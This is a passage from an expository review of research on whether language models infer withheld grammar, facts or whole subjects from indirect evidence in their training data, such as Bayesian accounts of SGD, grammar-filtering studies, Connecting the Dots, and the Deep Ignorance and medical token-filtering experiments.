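Fitting a Bayesian formula to trained networks does not explain why gradient descent should behave that way. One possible explanation is the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a random batch of examples, so the weights jitter as they move. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that this jitter would produce samples from the posterior if the noise were equally strong in every direction, constant throughout training and of the right overall size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that SGD with a constant learning rate (step size) first heads for an optimum and then bounces around near it, and that one can tune the bouncing to approximate a posterior. Neither result does much to explain why training ends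 near one optimum rather than another that treats withheld inputs differently.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) addresses that question more directly by estimating how often SGD arrives at each function that makes no errors on the training set, and comparing these frequencies with the functions' Bayesian posterior probabilities. The two correlated well, and a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability in both. The paper concludes that SGD behaves like a Bayesian "to first order", with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser, and that the preference for simple functions does not come mainly from SGD. Repeating the sampling on a large language model would take too much compute to be practical.

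Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, a trained network would differ from the ideal learner, because each run produces one function and not an average. The even-numbers learner with 3,072 rival exceptions, for example, gave a probability of one quarter to the answer 8. If each run drew one rule from that learner's posterior, a quarter of the runs would produce a network that always turns 7 into 8, and the rest a network that never does. Averaging over the runs would recover the probability of one quarter, but a developer normally releases only one network.

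### A consistency test for language models

For a commercial language model, nobody can write down the ideal predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, therefore tested for a kind of consistency that any Bayesian learner must have when it treats the order of its data as irrelevant. Suppose such a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees 15 heads in 50 flips. It gives heads a probability of $16/52$ on the next flip. If it first imagines that flip, the probability for the one after becomes $17/53$ when the imagined flip is heads and $16/53$ when it is tails. Averaged over the two,

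$$\frac{16}{52}\cdot\frac{17}{53}+\frac{36}{52}\cdot\frac{16}{53}=\frac{16}{52}$$

Data that a model generates itself add no information, so on average they should not change its predictions. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It would matter if a drug company used a language model to fill in results for patients who have not yet been treated, because the answer should not depend on which patient the model fills in first.

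Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, sequences of random data and had them generate continuations. When the models saw 50 coin-like observations and generated 25 more, most stayed within the range of a reference Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 often did not. Deviations were more frequent in continuations of 100. On normally distributed numbers, GPT-3.5 was the only model in the main comparison that did not clearly fail, but it deviated in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diseases.

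The researchers expected some trouble with long continuations, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as they received more data. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and came closer to the Bayesian rate for Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3.

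The results from Falck's team count against one version of the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, in which a model treats the examples in its prompt as interchangeable draws from one distribution. The team concludes that they falsify the hypothesis itself, but a Bayesian learner whose prior came from ordinary text might reasonably suspect a trend in a list of numbers and would then fail the same test. Any set of consistent probabilities over sequences is Bayesian under some prior, so the hypothesis can be tested only once someone specifies the prior. The team also used deliberately simple data and models that are now old, which leaves open how current systems would do on more natural tasks.

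### Training as a series of updates

Some AI safety researchers informally apply the Bayesian picture to all of a model's training. A network with random weights encodes a prior over ways of predicting text. Pretraining turns this prior into a posterior, the base model, which is then the prior for the fine-tuning that produces a chat assistant. The hypotheses are often characters, or "personas", whose writing the model could continue.

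Suppose a base model gives persona A a probability of 1 in 1,000 and persona B 1 in 100,000. If fine-tuning rules out every other persona but fits these two equally well, the assistant will be A with a probability of about 99% and B with about 1%. Fine-tuning leaves the odds at 100 to 1, which is why people who hold this view care so much about what pretraining teaches a model about each persona.

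They disagree about how far pretraining data can shift such odds. If A and B differ only in situations that no training text depicts, the data cannot distinguish them. But text can depict situations that developers could never stage as a test, such as an AI system still behaving well decades after people stopped checking on it.

Critics object that exact updating is too inefficient for anyone to train a network that way. It requires keeping track of every hypothesis, and for any given computing budget a local search such as SGD will find a good network sooner. SGD then delivers whichever good solution is easiest to reach, which may resemble the single most probable hypothesis more than an average. Safety schemes that need several rival hypotheses, for example to act only when all of them agree, would get no help from it. One reply is to train repeatedly from different random starting points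 and treat the results as samples. Critics doubt that this would provide enough variety, since networks from the same training procedure tend to be very alike. But similar networks are also what one would expect from sampling a posterior that concentrates on a few functions, as it did in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*

Real training also uses data inefficiently, as the exponent $1-\alpha$ suggests. This matters less when the permitted data provide no evidence about the withheld behaviour, because there is then no evidence to discount.

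A more awkward difference is that Bayes' rule does not include the settings of the training procedure. Wurgaft and colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate could bring a model closer to the path their formula predicted. For one regression model, this worked when the learning rate rose to its peak over the first 500 steps of training, but failed when it rose over the first 5,000. Exact Bayesian updating would also give the same posterior whatever order the data came in, so whether a document appeared in pretraining or fine-tuning would not matter.

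## Experiments that withhold a construction or a fact and leave indirect evidence

Researchers do not know the ideal predictions for English text, but they can still measure how much a model learns from indirect evidence by comparing two models, one trained on a whole corpus and the other on the same corpus without some construction or fact. Grammar suits this design well because a parser, a program that labels the grammatical structure of sentences, can find most examples of a construction, and linguists already know many related constructions that follow the same rules.

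### Removing fifteen constructions from Wikipedia

Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb has to agree with "sketch", even though "lights" is closer to it. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. Passing this test is easier than producing a construction unprompted, because a model can pass while giving both sentences a very low probability.

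Patil and collaborators (2024) introduced Filtered Corpus Training in *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They picked a construction, deleted every sentence in which a filter detected it, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared its score on minimal pairs with that of a model trained on unfiltered text. Their 15 filters together cover 31 of the 67 test sets in BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs with 1,000 pairs in each set.

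The text came from English Wikipedia. The filters removed between 0.1% and 18.5% of it, and the researchers then cut every corpus, including the unfiltered one, to 2.4 million sentences so that no model would do worse merely because it had fewer sentences to train on. They trained LSTMs and Transformers, with about 67 million weights each, and repeated every run five times.

Some filters removed a whole pattern. One deleted every phrase like "these red cars", in which an adjective separates "these" from its noun, but left phrases like "these cars". Other filters removed a pattern only when it contained the words in the test. A model might never see "these books", for example, but it would see "these" with other plural nouns and could learn from "the books are" that "books" is plural.

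In Patil's introductory example, accuracy on sentences like the one about the sketch falls from 81.3% to 74.2% when the training data contains no subjects with a prepositional phrase attached. Most of the other filters lowered accuracy by less. On the test sets targeted by a filter, the Transformers averaged 68.8% and the LSTMs 66.7%, a difference that could be chance. Yet the Transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text, with an average uncertainty equivalent to choosing evenly among about 47 words, compared with 54 for the LSTMs. Patil concludes that learners may not strictly need direct examples to generalise correctly.

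The small losses deserve limited weight, partly because some of the unfiltered models had little ability for a filter to damage. When another team retrained the unfiltered Transformers, the models scored 31% on one of the fifteen phenomena and 55% on another, where guessing would give 50% on each.

The filters were also narrow. One concerned the rule that a reflexive such as "himself" refers to the whole subject, not to a name inside it. It removed sentences where the name is in a relative clause, like "The man who met Mary hurt himself", but left sentences like "Mary's brother hurt himself", which follow the same rule. The model therefore had to apply a familiar rule in a new setting, which is much less than discovering the rule.

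### Which sentences carried the evidence

If a model learns a construction it has never seen, the evidence for it must come from something else in the corpus. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked for that evidence for phrases like "a beautiful five days". These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with singular nouns and the number normally comes before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days".

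They trained Transformers on a corpus of 100 million words that contained 2,448 such phrases, or about one in every 4,700 utterances. To pass the test, a model had to score the correct phrase above four corrupted versions: one with the adjective and the number swapped, and three that each lacked the article, the adjective or the number. A model that guessed independently on each of the four comparisons would pass 6.25% of the time.

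Models trained on the full corpus passed 70% of the tests, while those trained without any of the phrases the researchers had detected passed 47%. The much larger GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 passed 78% and 83%. Simple models that predict each word from the previous one or three words passed none, so frequent word sequences alone do not explain the result.

The filter might have missed some examples. On a set that the researchers labelled by hand, their search pattern found 17 out of 18. They assumed, pessimistically, that it had missed 300 phrases in the corpus. To test whether so few could teach a construction, they added 300 phrases with a scrambled word order. The models learned almost nothing about the scrambled order, so 300 missed examples of the real one probably would not have taught them much either.

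A related comparison seems to me the most persuasive result in the paper.

The researchers replaced every phrase like "a beautiful five days" in the training corpus with one in an order that English doesn't use, like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this corpus passed 37% of the tests for the altered order and about 43% of the tests for the English order, which they had never seen. The rest of the corpus must have favoured the English order.

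To find out which parts did, Misra and Mahowald removed four groups of related sentences, one at a time, from corpora that already lacked the construction. They measured the effect with a score that corrects for how common the individual words are:

$$\text{score}(C)=\frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C\mid\text{prefix})}{p_u(C)}$$

Here $C$ is the phrase, $|C|$ is its length, $p_m$ is the model's probability for it given the preceding words, and $p_u$ is the product of the frequencies of its separate tokens.

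Three of the four removals lowered the score substantially. One took out phrases such as "a few days", in which "a" precedes a plural noun. Another also took out sentences such as "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural measurement as a single thing. The third, a cruder removal, deleted sentences until adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often. Adjectives had originally done so about 15 times as often as numbers. This removed about 570,000 utterances, but deleting the same amount of text at random lowered the score less, so the loss of text alone does not explain the drop.

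The fourth group contained phrases such as "the usual forty dollars", which look most like the missing construction because they differ from it only in the first word. Removing them had almost no effect. "The" goes with both singular and plural nouns, so such phrases are about as probable whether or not English allows "a" before a plural, which in Bayesian terms makes them weak evidence that it does.

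Removing related constructions had less effect when the corpus still included the construction itself. The variety of the direct examples also mattered. The researchers split the 2,448 phrases into two halves, one with a wide range of words and one that repeated the same few. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied half, although varying only the numbers made no difference. Variety similarly helped the learner in the earlier example about last digits.

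### Searching the whole corpus for indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the related constructions they had thought of. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead ranked every sentence in the corpus by its estimated effect on a model's grammar. They used the same Wikipedia text and the same 15 phenomena as Patil.

For each minimal pair, let $m$ be the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. The measure of failure is

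$$f=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

which is close to zero when the model strongly prefers the right sentence and large when it strongly prefers the wrong one. A method called influence functions then estimates how $f$ would change if training had left out sentence $i$:

$$f(\text{without } i)-f\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\,q^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

$N$ is the number of training sentences. The vector $g_i$ points in the direction in which the loss on sentence $i$ rises fastest as the weights change, and $q$ points in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. If the two point the same way, training on the sentence also improves the grammar. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. It is too large to invert exactly, so the researchers approximated it, and they rescaled the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

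For each phenomenon, they then discarded the direct evidence and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. Because the formula is only approximate for neural networks, they checked it by deleting those sentences and retraining from scratch. Accuracy fell further than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies. This held for all 15 phenomena in all five of the models they started from, with an extra loss of 3 to 44 percentage points and a median of about 12.

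The direct evidence stayed in the corpus during these runs but did not make up for the deleted indirect evidence. Five phenomena had enough direct examples for the researchers to delete 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. The comparison somewhat favours the indirect evidence, because the researchers deleted the most influential indirect sentences but chose the direct ones at random and left other direct examples in place.

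The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random ones did, but they resembled the test sentences much more in structure. Each filter looks for several structural conditions at once. For the 11 phenomena where Dai and colleagues could make the comparison, the indirect evidence met a larger share of those conditions than random sentences did, typically by a factor of 4.7. One influential sentence for the rule about reflexives was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive and a subject with a distracting name inside it, but no relative clause.

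The indirect evidence was also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Deleting a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting the evidence for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3. Phenomena in the same grammatical category shared more of their evidence (11.7% on average) than phenomena in different categories (5.8%).

The biggest losses were mostly on phenomena where the models scored poorly even with the full corpus. An exception was a group of tests on "only". The models scored 82% on these with the full corpus, but deleting the indirect evidence lowered the score by 42 points more than deleting random sentences did. A good score can therefore depend on a small part of the corpus. The researchers did not check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so some of it may have been direct evidence that the filters missed. They expect that the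 filters missed little, because they tended to remove too much.

The distinction between direct and indirect evidence comes from research on how children learn language. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) applied it to language models using invented words. Dai and colleagues cite that paper as finding only weak generalisation.

### Learning from as much text as a child hears

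Linguists call the case for innate constraints on children's grammar the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Experiments that withhold direct evidence from models bear on this argument only if the models receive about as much language as a child does. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PoSH-Bench, to test the argument. They trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly the range of estimates for a child's first five years.

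They tested four constructions that linguists often cite in this debate:

- Yes-or-no questions move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, not the first one in the sentence. "The man who is eating can sing" becomes "Can the man who is eating sing?"
- Some phrases are "islands", from which a question word cannot come. One can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
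- Reflexives must refer to something nearby. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word cannot be "himself".
- "Want to" cannot always shrink to "wanna". "Who do you want to laugh?" does not become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

Direct evidence, here meaning sentences that rule out the wrong rule, is rare even before any is removed. About 0.2% of sentences provide it for questions and 0.07% for reflexives, and the researchers count none for "wanna". They trained some models on a corpus without these sentences and others on a corpus of the same size that had them at their natural rate. The percentages below are for Transformers, and guessing would score 50%.

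| Construction | 10M words, without direct evidence | 10M words, with it | 50M words, without it | 50M words, with it | 100M words, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

Yang and colleagues' Transformers beat chance on all four constructions after training on only 10 million words with no direct evidence, but only barely on questions and reflexives. Training on five times as much text improved their results on reflexives but not on questions. Children between about four and a half and six get 80% of such questions right, and six-year-olds get 89% right on reflexives. The comparison with the models is rough because children act out sentences or produce them, while the models are tested by comparing probabilities.

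Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. The models without it did better on "wanna", possibly because removing other questions made "wanna" more prominent. The models that had seen direct examples also failed on questions, so the filter did not cause that failure.

### Whether scarcity or architecture was the limit

A model might fail on a construction either because the corpus contains too little evidence or because the network cannot learn the rule from any realistic amount. Results on the questions in PoSH-Bench suggest the first explanation. GPT-2 has the same architecture as the models that Yang and colleagues trained on 30 million words or more, but had 40 gigabytes of training data. It scored 78.7% on questions and 95.1% on islands. GPT-5.4, a far larger recent model, scored over 90% on every part of the benchmark.

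GPT-2 scored only 43.6% on "wanna", well below small models trained mostly on speech. It was trained mainly on written language, where people seldom use "wanna". In 100 million words of Wikipedia, only about one sentence in 9,000 contained it. So a large corpus can have less of the relevant evidence than a small one.

These comparisons cannot isolate indirect evidence, because a bigger corpus also has more direct examples. A more controlled experiment from 2026 kept the corpus small and added direct evidence. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) on 100 million tokens of ordinary web text and identified the nine BLiMP test sets on which it did worst. They then added synthetic sentences containing the relevant constructions, which made up 1% of the data. Accuracy improved substantially on eight of the nine test sets, and overall grammar performance stayed the same or rose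 slightly.

The largest improvement they highlight, from 20.9% to 69.4%, was on a rule about "only" and "ever". "Only the guests whom Ann invited have ever complained" is grammatical, but "The guests whom only Ann invited have ever complained" is not, because "only" is inside the relative clause and doesn't apply to the whole sentence.

A score of 20.9% is much worse than guessing. The model ranked the ungrammatical sentence above the grammatical one about four times out of five, so what it had learned from the web text led it to the wrong answer. Perhaps it had learned that "only" and "ever" tend to occur close together, which favours the second sentence. Indirect evidence can mislead a learner as well as leave it uncertain, and a misled learner gets worse with more of the same text.

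Accuracy on the ninth test set, which covers reflexives with a distracting noun inside the subject, stayed below chance even with the added sentences. It is more likely that 1% of a small corpus was too little, or that the synthetic examples were unsuitable, than that the architecture can't learn the rule. GPT-2's results in PoSH-Bench are evidence against an architectural limit. It scored 77.5% on the reflexive pairs there, half of which concern a similar rule, so it must have scored at least 55% on that half.

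Architecture does make some difference. In PoSH-Bench, LSTMs trained on 50 million words without direct evidence scored 45.8% on questions, below chance. Yang and colleagues also tried to help Transformers learn grammar, for instance by training their attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect a prediction) to follow each sentence's grammatical structure. This clearly raised scores on broad tests of grammar, but the gains on the four constructions were much smaller and less consistent.

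### Inferring a fact that no document states

Unlike a grammatical construction, a fact may have nothing similar to it in the corpus, as with the deleted lottery number. But other documents may still narrow it down, for example by giving an unnamed city's distance from other places. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can combine such hints through out-of-context inference, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over its training documents when none of them is in the prompt.

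The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements each about Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each city appeared only under a random label such as "City 50337". Every statement gave the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, with some noise added to the distances. No statement named the hidden city or revealed its country.

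When asked afterwards which city the label stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. Guessing at random among these five cities would score 20%. On multiple-choice questions about what people eat in that city, the model also gave the right food an average probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

To account for lucky answers, the researchers usually measured a baseline by asking the model about one label and scoring its response against the correct answer for another. If the model tends to say "Paris" whatever the label, the baseline rises too, so only the difference between the model's actual score and the baseline counts as learning.

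Four other tasks hid different kinds of information:

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | inputs and outputs of 19 named functions | a definition of each function | correct for most simple functions, poor on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | outputs from two functions with no names | which two functions were involved | above the baseline but poor |
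| Coins | results of single flips | how biased each coin is | low accuracy, but a detectable difference between biases |
| Parity | whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | the value of each hidden digit | 80% average probability on the correct value |

In the functions task, the model was trained only on pairs of numbers, yet it could often write the function's definition in Python and work out an input from an output. Functions such as $x+14$ are common in ordinary text, so the researchers also tried unusual constants, and the model still did well on functions such as $x+883$.

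The task with two unnamed functions was hardest. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but could rarely identify the functions that produced them. That task had no label, such as "City 50337", to which the model could attach what it had learned.

The researchers also put up to 200 of the training statements into the prompt and did not let the model reason in writing. It failed on the cities, the coins and the parity puzzle, and did worse than the fine-tuned model on the other two tasks. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had combined the hints during training rather than recalling them one by one when asked.

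In the experiment on cities, the model had already learned about Paris and inferred that a new label referred to it. *Connecting the Dots* presents this result as a warning about filtering, but a filter that removes a dangerous subject also removes much of the knowledge needed to interpret any remaining hints. The experiment on functions is a closer parallel because the model had to construct some of the definitions, though it built them from arithmetic it had already learned.

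The training set also made the hidden information easier to infer than it would usually be, because every document concerned that information and thousands contained similar evidence. In pretraining data, a few hints might be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The researchers thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could make inferences complex enough to be dangerous. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their success rates don't indicate the upper limit for current systems.

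### How many traces, how many steps and how large a model

The number of traces that a learner needs depends on how much each one distinguishes between the possible answers. Three exact distances to known places are normally enough to fix a point on the globe. A coin flip is much less informative. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the alternative is 70%, each flip favours the truth on average by

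$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.7}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.3}\approx 0.037\text{ bits}$$

so even an ideal learner needs many flips. *Connecting the Dots* calculates that telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122. By comparing the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to each answer, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The models had evidently combined evidence from a large number of documents, none of which meant much alone.

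The city experiment supplied about 5,000 statements, though three might have been enough in principle. The researchers did not look for the smallest number that works, so the experiment does not show how many hints a filter could safely leave. The city statements are more comparable to the thousands of related phrases in the grammar experiments, such as the 55,000 like "a few days", than to a handful of stray documents.

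Questions that take several steps are harder for the model than single-step ones, particularly when it has to infer more than one of the facts involved. To name the food of City 50337, the model had to infer only the city, because it had learned the city's food in pretraining. In the functions task, it had to use two newly inferred facts at once to combine two functions. Even after training on such combinations of other functions, it exceeded the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20 points when it had to add or subtract functions.

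Suppose a conclusion needs three hidden facts and the model has each one with a probability of 0.56, independently of the others. It would have all three about 18% of the time, and might still have difficulty combining them. A model that can write out its reasoning could do far better, since it could state each inferred fact and then draw on what it had written. The tests in *Connecting the Dots* did not allow this.

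Larger models seem to do better with the same evidence. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models trained on, using the same data. In the cities task, its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. With the coins, the parity puzzle and the mixture of functions, GPT-4 was no better at the training task but was better at inferring the withheld information. OpenAI may have built or fine-tuned the two models differently, so size might not be the only cause.

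Larger models may also use different evidence. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the most influential training texts for a larger model shared fewer words with the question. A filter based on a subject's vocabulary is least likely to catch such texts.

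## Experiments that filter a whole subject out of pretraining

Removing a whole subject from the training data leaves a model much less to infer from than removing a single construction or fact. But no filter catches everything, and a model can learn a surprising amount from what gets through.

### French in an English corpus

OpenAI left non-English web pages out of GPT-2's training data, so the only French the model learned from was in scraps inside English pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues print several examples in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. In one, a news report quotes a politician in French and then translates the quote.

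According to a later reader's summary of *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, GPT-2's training data included 10 megabytes of French. The whole corpus was 40 gigabytes, so about one part in 4,000 was French. To get translations, the researchers gave GPT-2 some pairs in the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign.

GPT-2 learned the language from text that the filter had missed, rather than reconstructing it without examples. This text was especially useful because people who quote a foreign language to English readers usually explain what it means. The ten megabytes that remained held about a million and a half words, or some fifteen novels. That was only one part in 4,000 of the training data, but a model's learning depends on how much material is left and how informative it is, and you can't tell either from a percentage.

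### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove as much of one subject as possible from the pretraining data. They chose "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning biology related to weapons but harmless enough for a public exam. The exam, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 four-option questions.

The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to a classifier, a small network that estimates whether the text concerns the withheld subject. Together, the two stages added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

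The researchers also tried a stricter filter that used no classifier and deleted every document containing two terms from a blocklist. This removed 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main stage of pretraining. Many of those must have been harmless, since fewer than half of the documents the blocklist flagged in a mixed test set were about the subject.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were a final stage, called annealing, that included extra scientific papers and exam-style questions. Models trained on filtered data repeated a little of it so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score 25% on either version of the biothreat exam.

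| Filter | Biothreat exam, options shown | Biothreat exam, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist only, throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist only, then both stages for annealing | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The average test score fell by half a point with the strictest filter and rose by one or two points with the others. Nearly all of that rise came from a single test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it probably means little.

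### Questions that a model can guess

The exam results are harder to interpret, because people can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question from how the options are written. Someone who picked the longest option every time would score 46% on WMDP-Bio.

To find the guessable questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the options without the questions. The three scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers then set aside the 405 questions that all three answered correctly. On those questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the model with the strictest filter still scored 49%. The first column of results in the table covers only the remaining 868.

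Some of those 868 questions must still be guessable, because a question stayed in if one of the three models got it wrong. Llama 3.3, the best guesser, got 54.67% of all the questions right, or about 696. Subtracting the 405 leaves about 291 correct answers on the remaining 868, or 34%, all given without reading the questions. The filtered models scored 34% to 35%. Llama 3.3 is ten times their size and may be better at guessing, and the other two guessers would have scored only 29% and 27% on the same questions. Still, much of the filtered models' lead over chance could come from the wording of the options rather than from knowledge of biology.

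The version with hidden options avoids most of this problem. The researchers give the model only the question and calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers, corrected for length. The filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the test detected no knowledge. But the test is not very sensitive, since the unfiltered model scored only 36%.

A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed many exams from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

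The researchers also tried filling the gap with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite papers on the subject to be wrong, then trained filtered models on the results. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the exam scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing exam answers. If so, a filter that deleted only the true statements about a subject would still leave a lot for a model to use.

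### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole document, although many documents mention a subject only in passing. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of a corpus in which about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, according to their classifier. Their document filter removed 18% of the documents, so nearly six in ten stayed in the corpus despite containing medical tokens. About half of the tokens in the deleted documents had nothing to do with medicine.

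Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered single tokens. They got the token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one kind of content. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them responded strongly. They then extended each label to neighbouring tokens where the features responded more weakly, so the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder over a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier to do the labelling instead.

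The experiments used two methods to withhold the labelled tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a blank marker, so the model can't read it as context either. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about a medical term from the words around it. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

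The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. On two sets of questions from medical entrance and licensing exams, the largest filtered models scored around chance, whether the researchers had filtered documents or tokens. Scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall noticeably. The researchers tested only their largest models on these exams because the smaller ones did too badly even when trained on unfiltered data, so the exams do not measure how the effect changes with model size.

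They also asked the models ordinary health questions and had another language model grade the replies. With token filtering, correct answers were at least ten times rarer than with no filter (the paper's text gives a factor of ten, and a caption gives up to twenty). Document filtering did less damage. When asked how adults get botulism, the model with document filtering mentioned contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. The model with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Enough information had evidently slipped past the document filter for the first model to link botulism to food poisoning, whereas the second may have been guessing mostly from the sound of the word.

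### Why the slowdown is so large and grows with scale

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is a slowdown of more than 7,000 for token removal in their largest model, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Let $L_f(C)$ be the filtered model's loss on medical text after training with compute $C$, and let $C_b(L)$ be the compute that an unfiltered model needs to reach a loss of $L$. The slowdown is

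$$S(C)=\frac{C}{C_b\bigl(L_f(C)\bigr)}$$

The loss of language models tends to fall as a power of compute. If it is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones, the slowdown becomes

$$S(C)=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Because of the exponent $1/\alpha$, small differences in loss correspond to very large differences in compute. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, for example, a filtered model whose loss is 19% higher than the unfiltered model's would have a 30-fold slowdown, and one whose loss is 56% higher would have a 7,000-fold slowdown.

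The slowdown grows with scale because the two exponents differ. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improved more slowly than unfiltered ones on medical text, so $\beta$ was smaller than $\alpha$. If the exponents were equal, the slowdown would stay constant, but if $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundred times as much compute would make the slowdown ten times as large. This would be expected if unfiltered models keep learning more medicine as they grow, while filtered models soon learn what they can from the little medical text left in their data.

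These slowdowns can also be expressed as model sizes. In the kind of training that Rathi and Radford used, the amount of data grows in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows roughly with the square of its size. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-weight model with document filtering predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million weights. With token removal, it does about as well as an unfiltered model of 22 million weights.

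However, the smallest model in the main series had 61 million weights, and by the same rule the largest used only about 900 times as much compute. The 7,000-fold slowdown apparently depends on extending the unfiltered curve beyond the models that define it. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but token filtering clearly had a much larger effect than document filtering, both at the largest size and at every smaller one.

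### Labelling errors and the cost to biology

The classifier disagrees with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To test how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained new models with up to 521 million weights. A few extra errors made the filter much less effective, but once the error rate was high, more errors made little difference. This fits the idea that a little direct evidence helps a learner a lot when it has almost none.

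Developers can compensate for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything that looks remotely medical. The filter then deletes more of the medical text, but also plenty of harmless text. Large models can learn the permitted subjects from what is left, so this approach works better as models grow, though it still lowers general performance.

Filtering out medicine does most of its unintended damage to models' knowledge of biology. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and human physiology as medicine, and non-medical biochemistry and genetics as biology, and no classifier could separate these cleanly. Models trained with token filtering scored slightly lower on biology exams, but for the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did.

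The timing of the filter also matters. When the researchers began filtering only after the first 40% of training, the eventual slowdown was about ten times smaller. By then the model had presumably learned a good deal of medicine, and it did not forget all of it once filtering began.

### How much training restores the subject

The slowdown indicates how little of the subject a model has learned, but it doesn't measure how fast the model could catch up. Filtering has a less impressive effect on catch-up speed.

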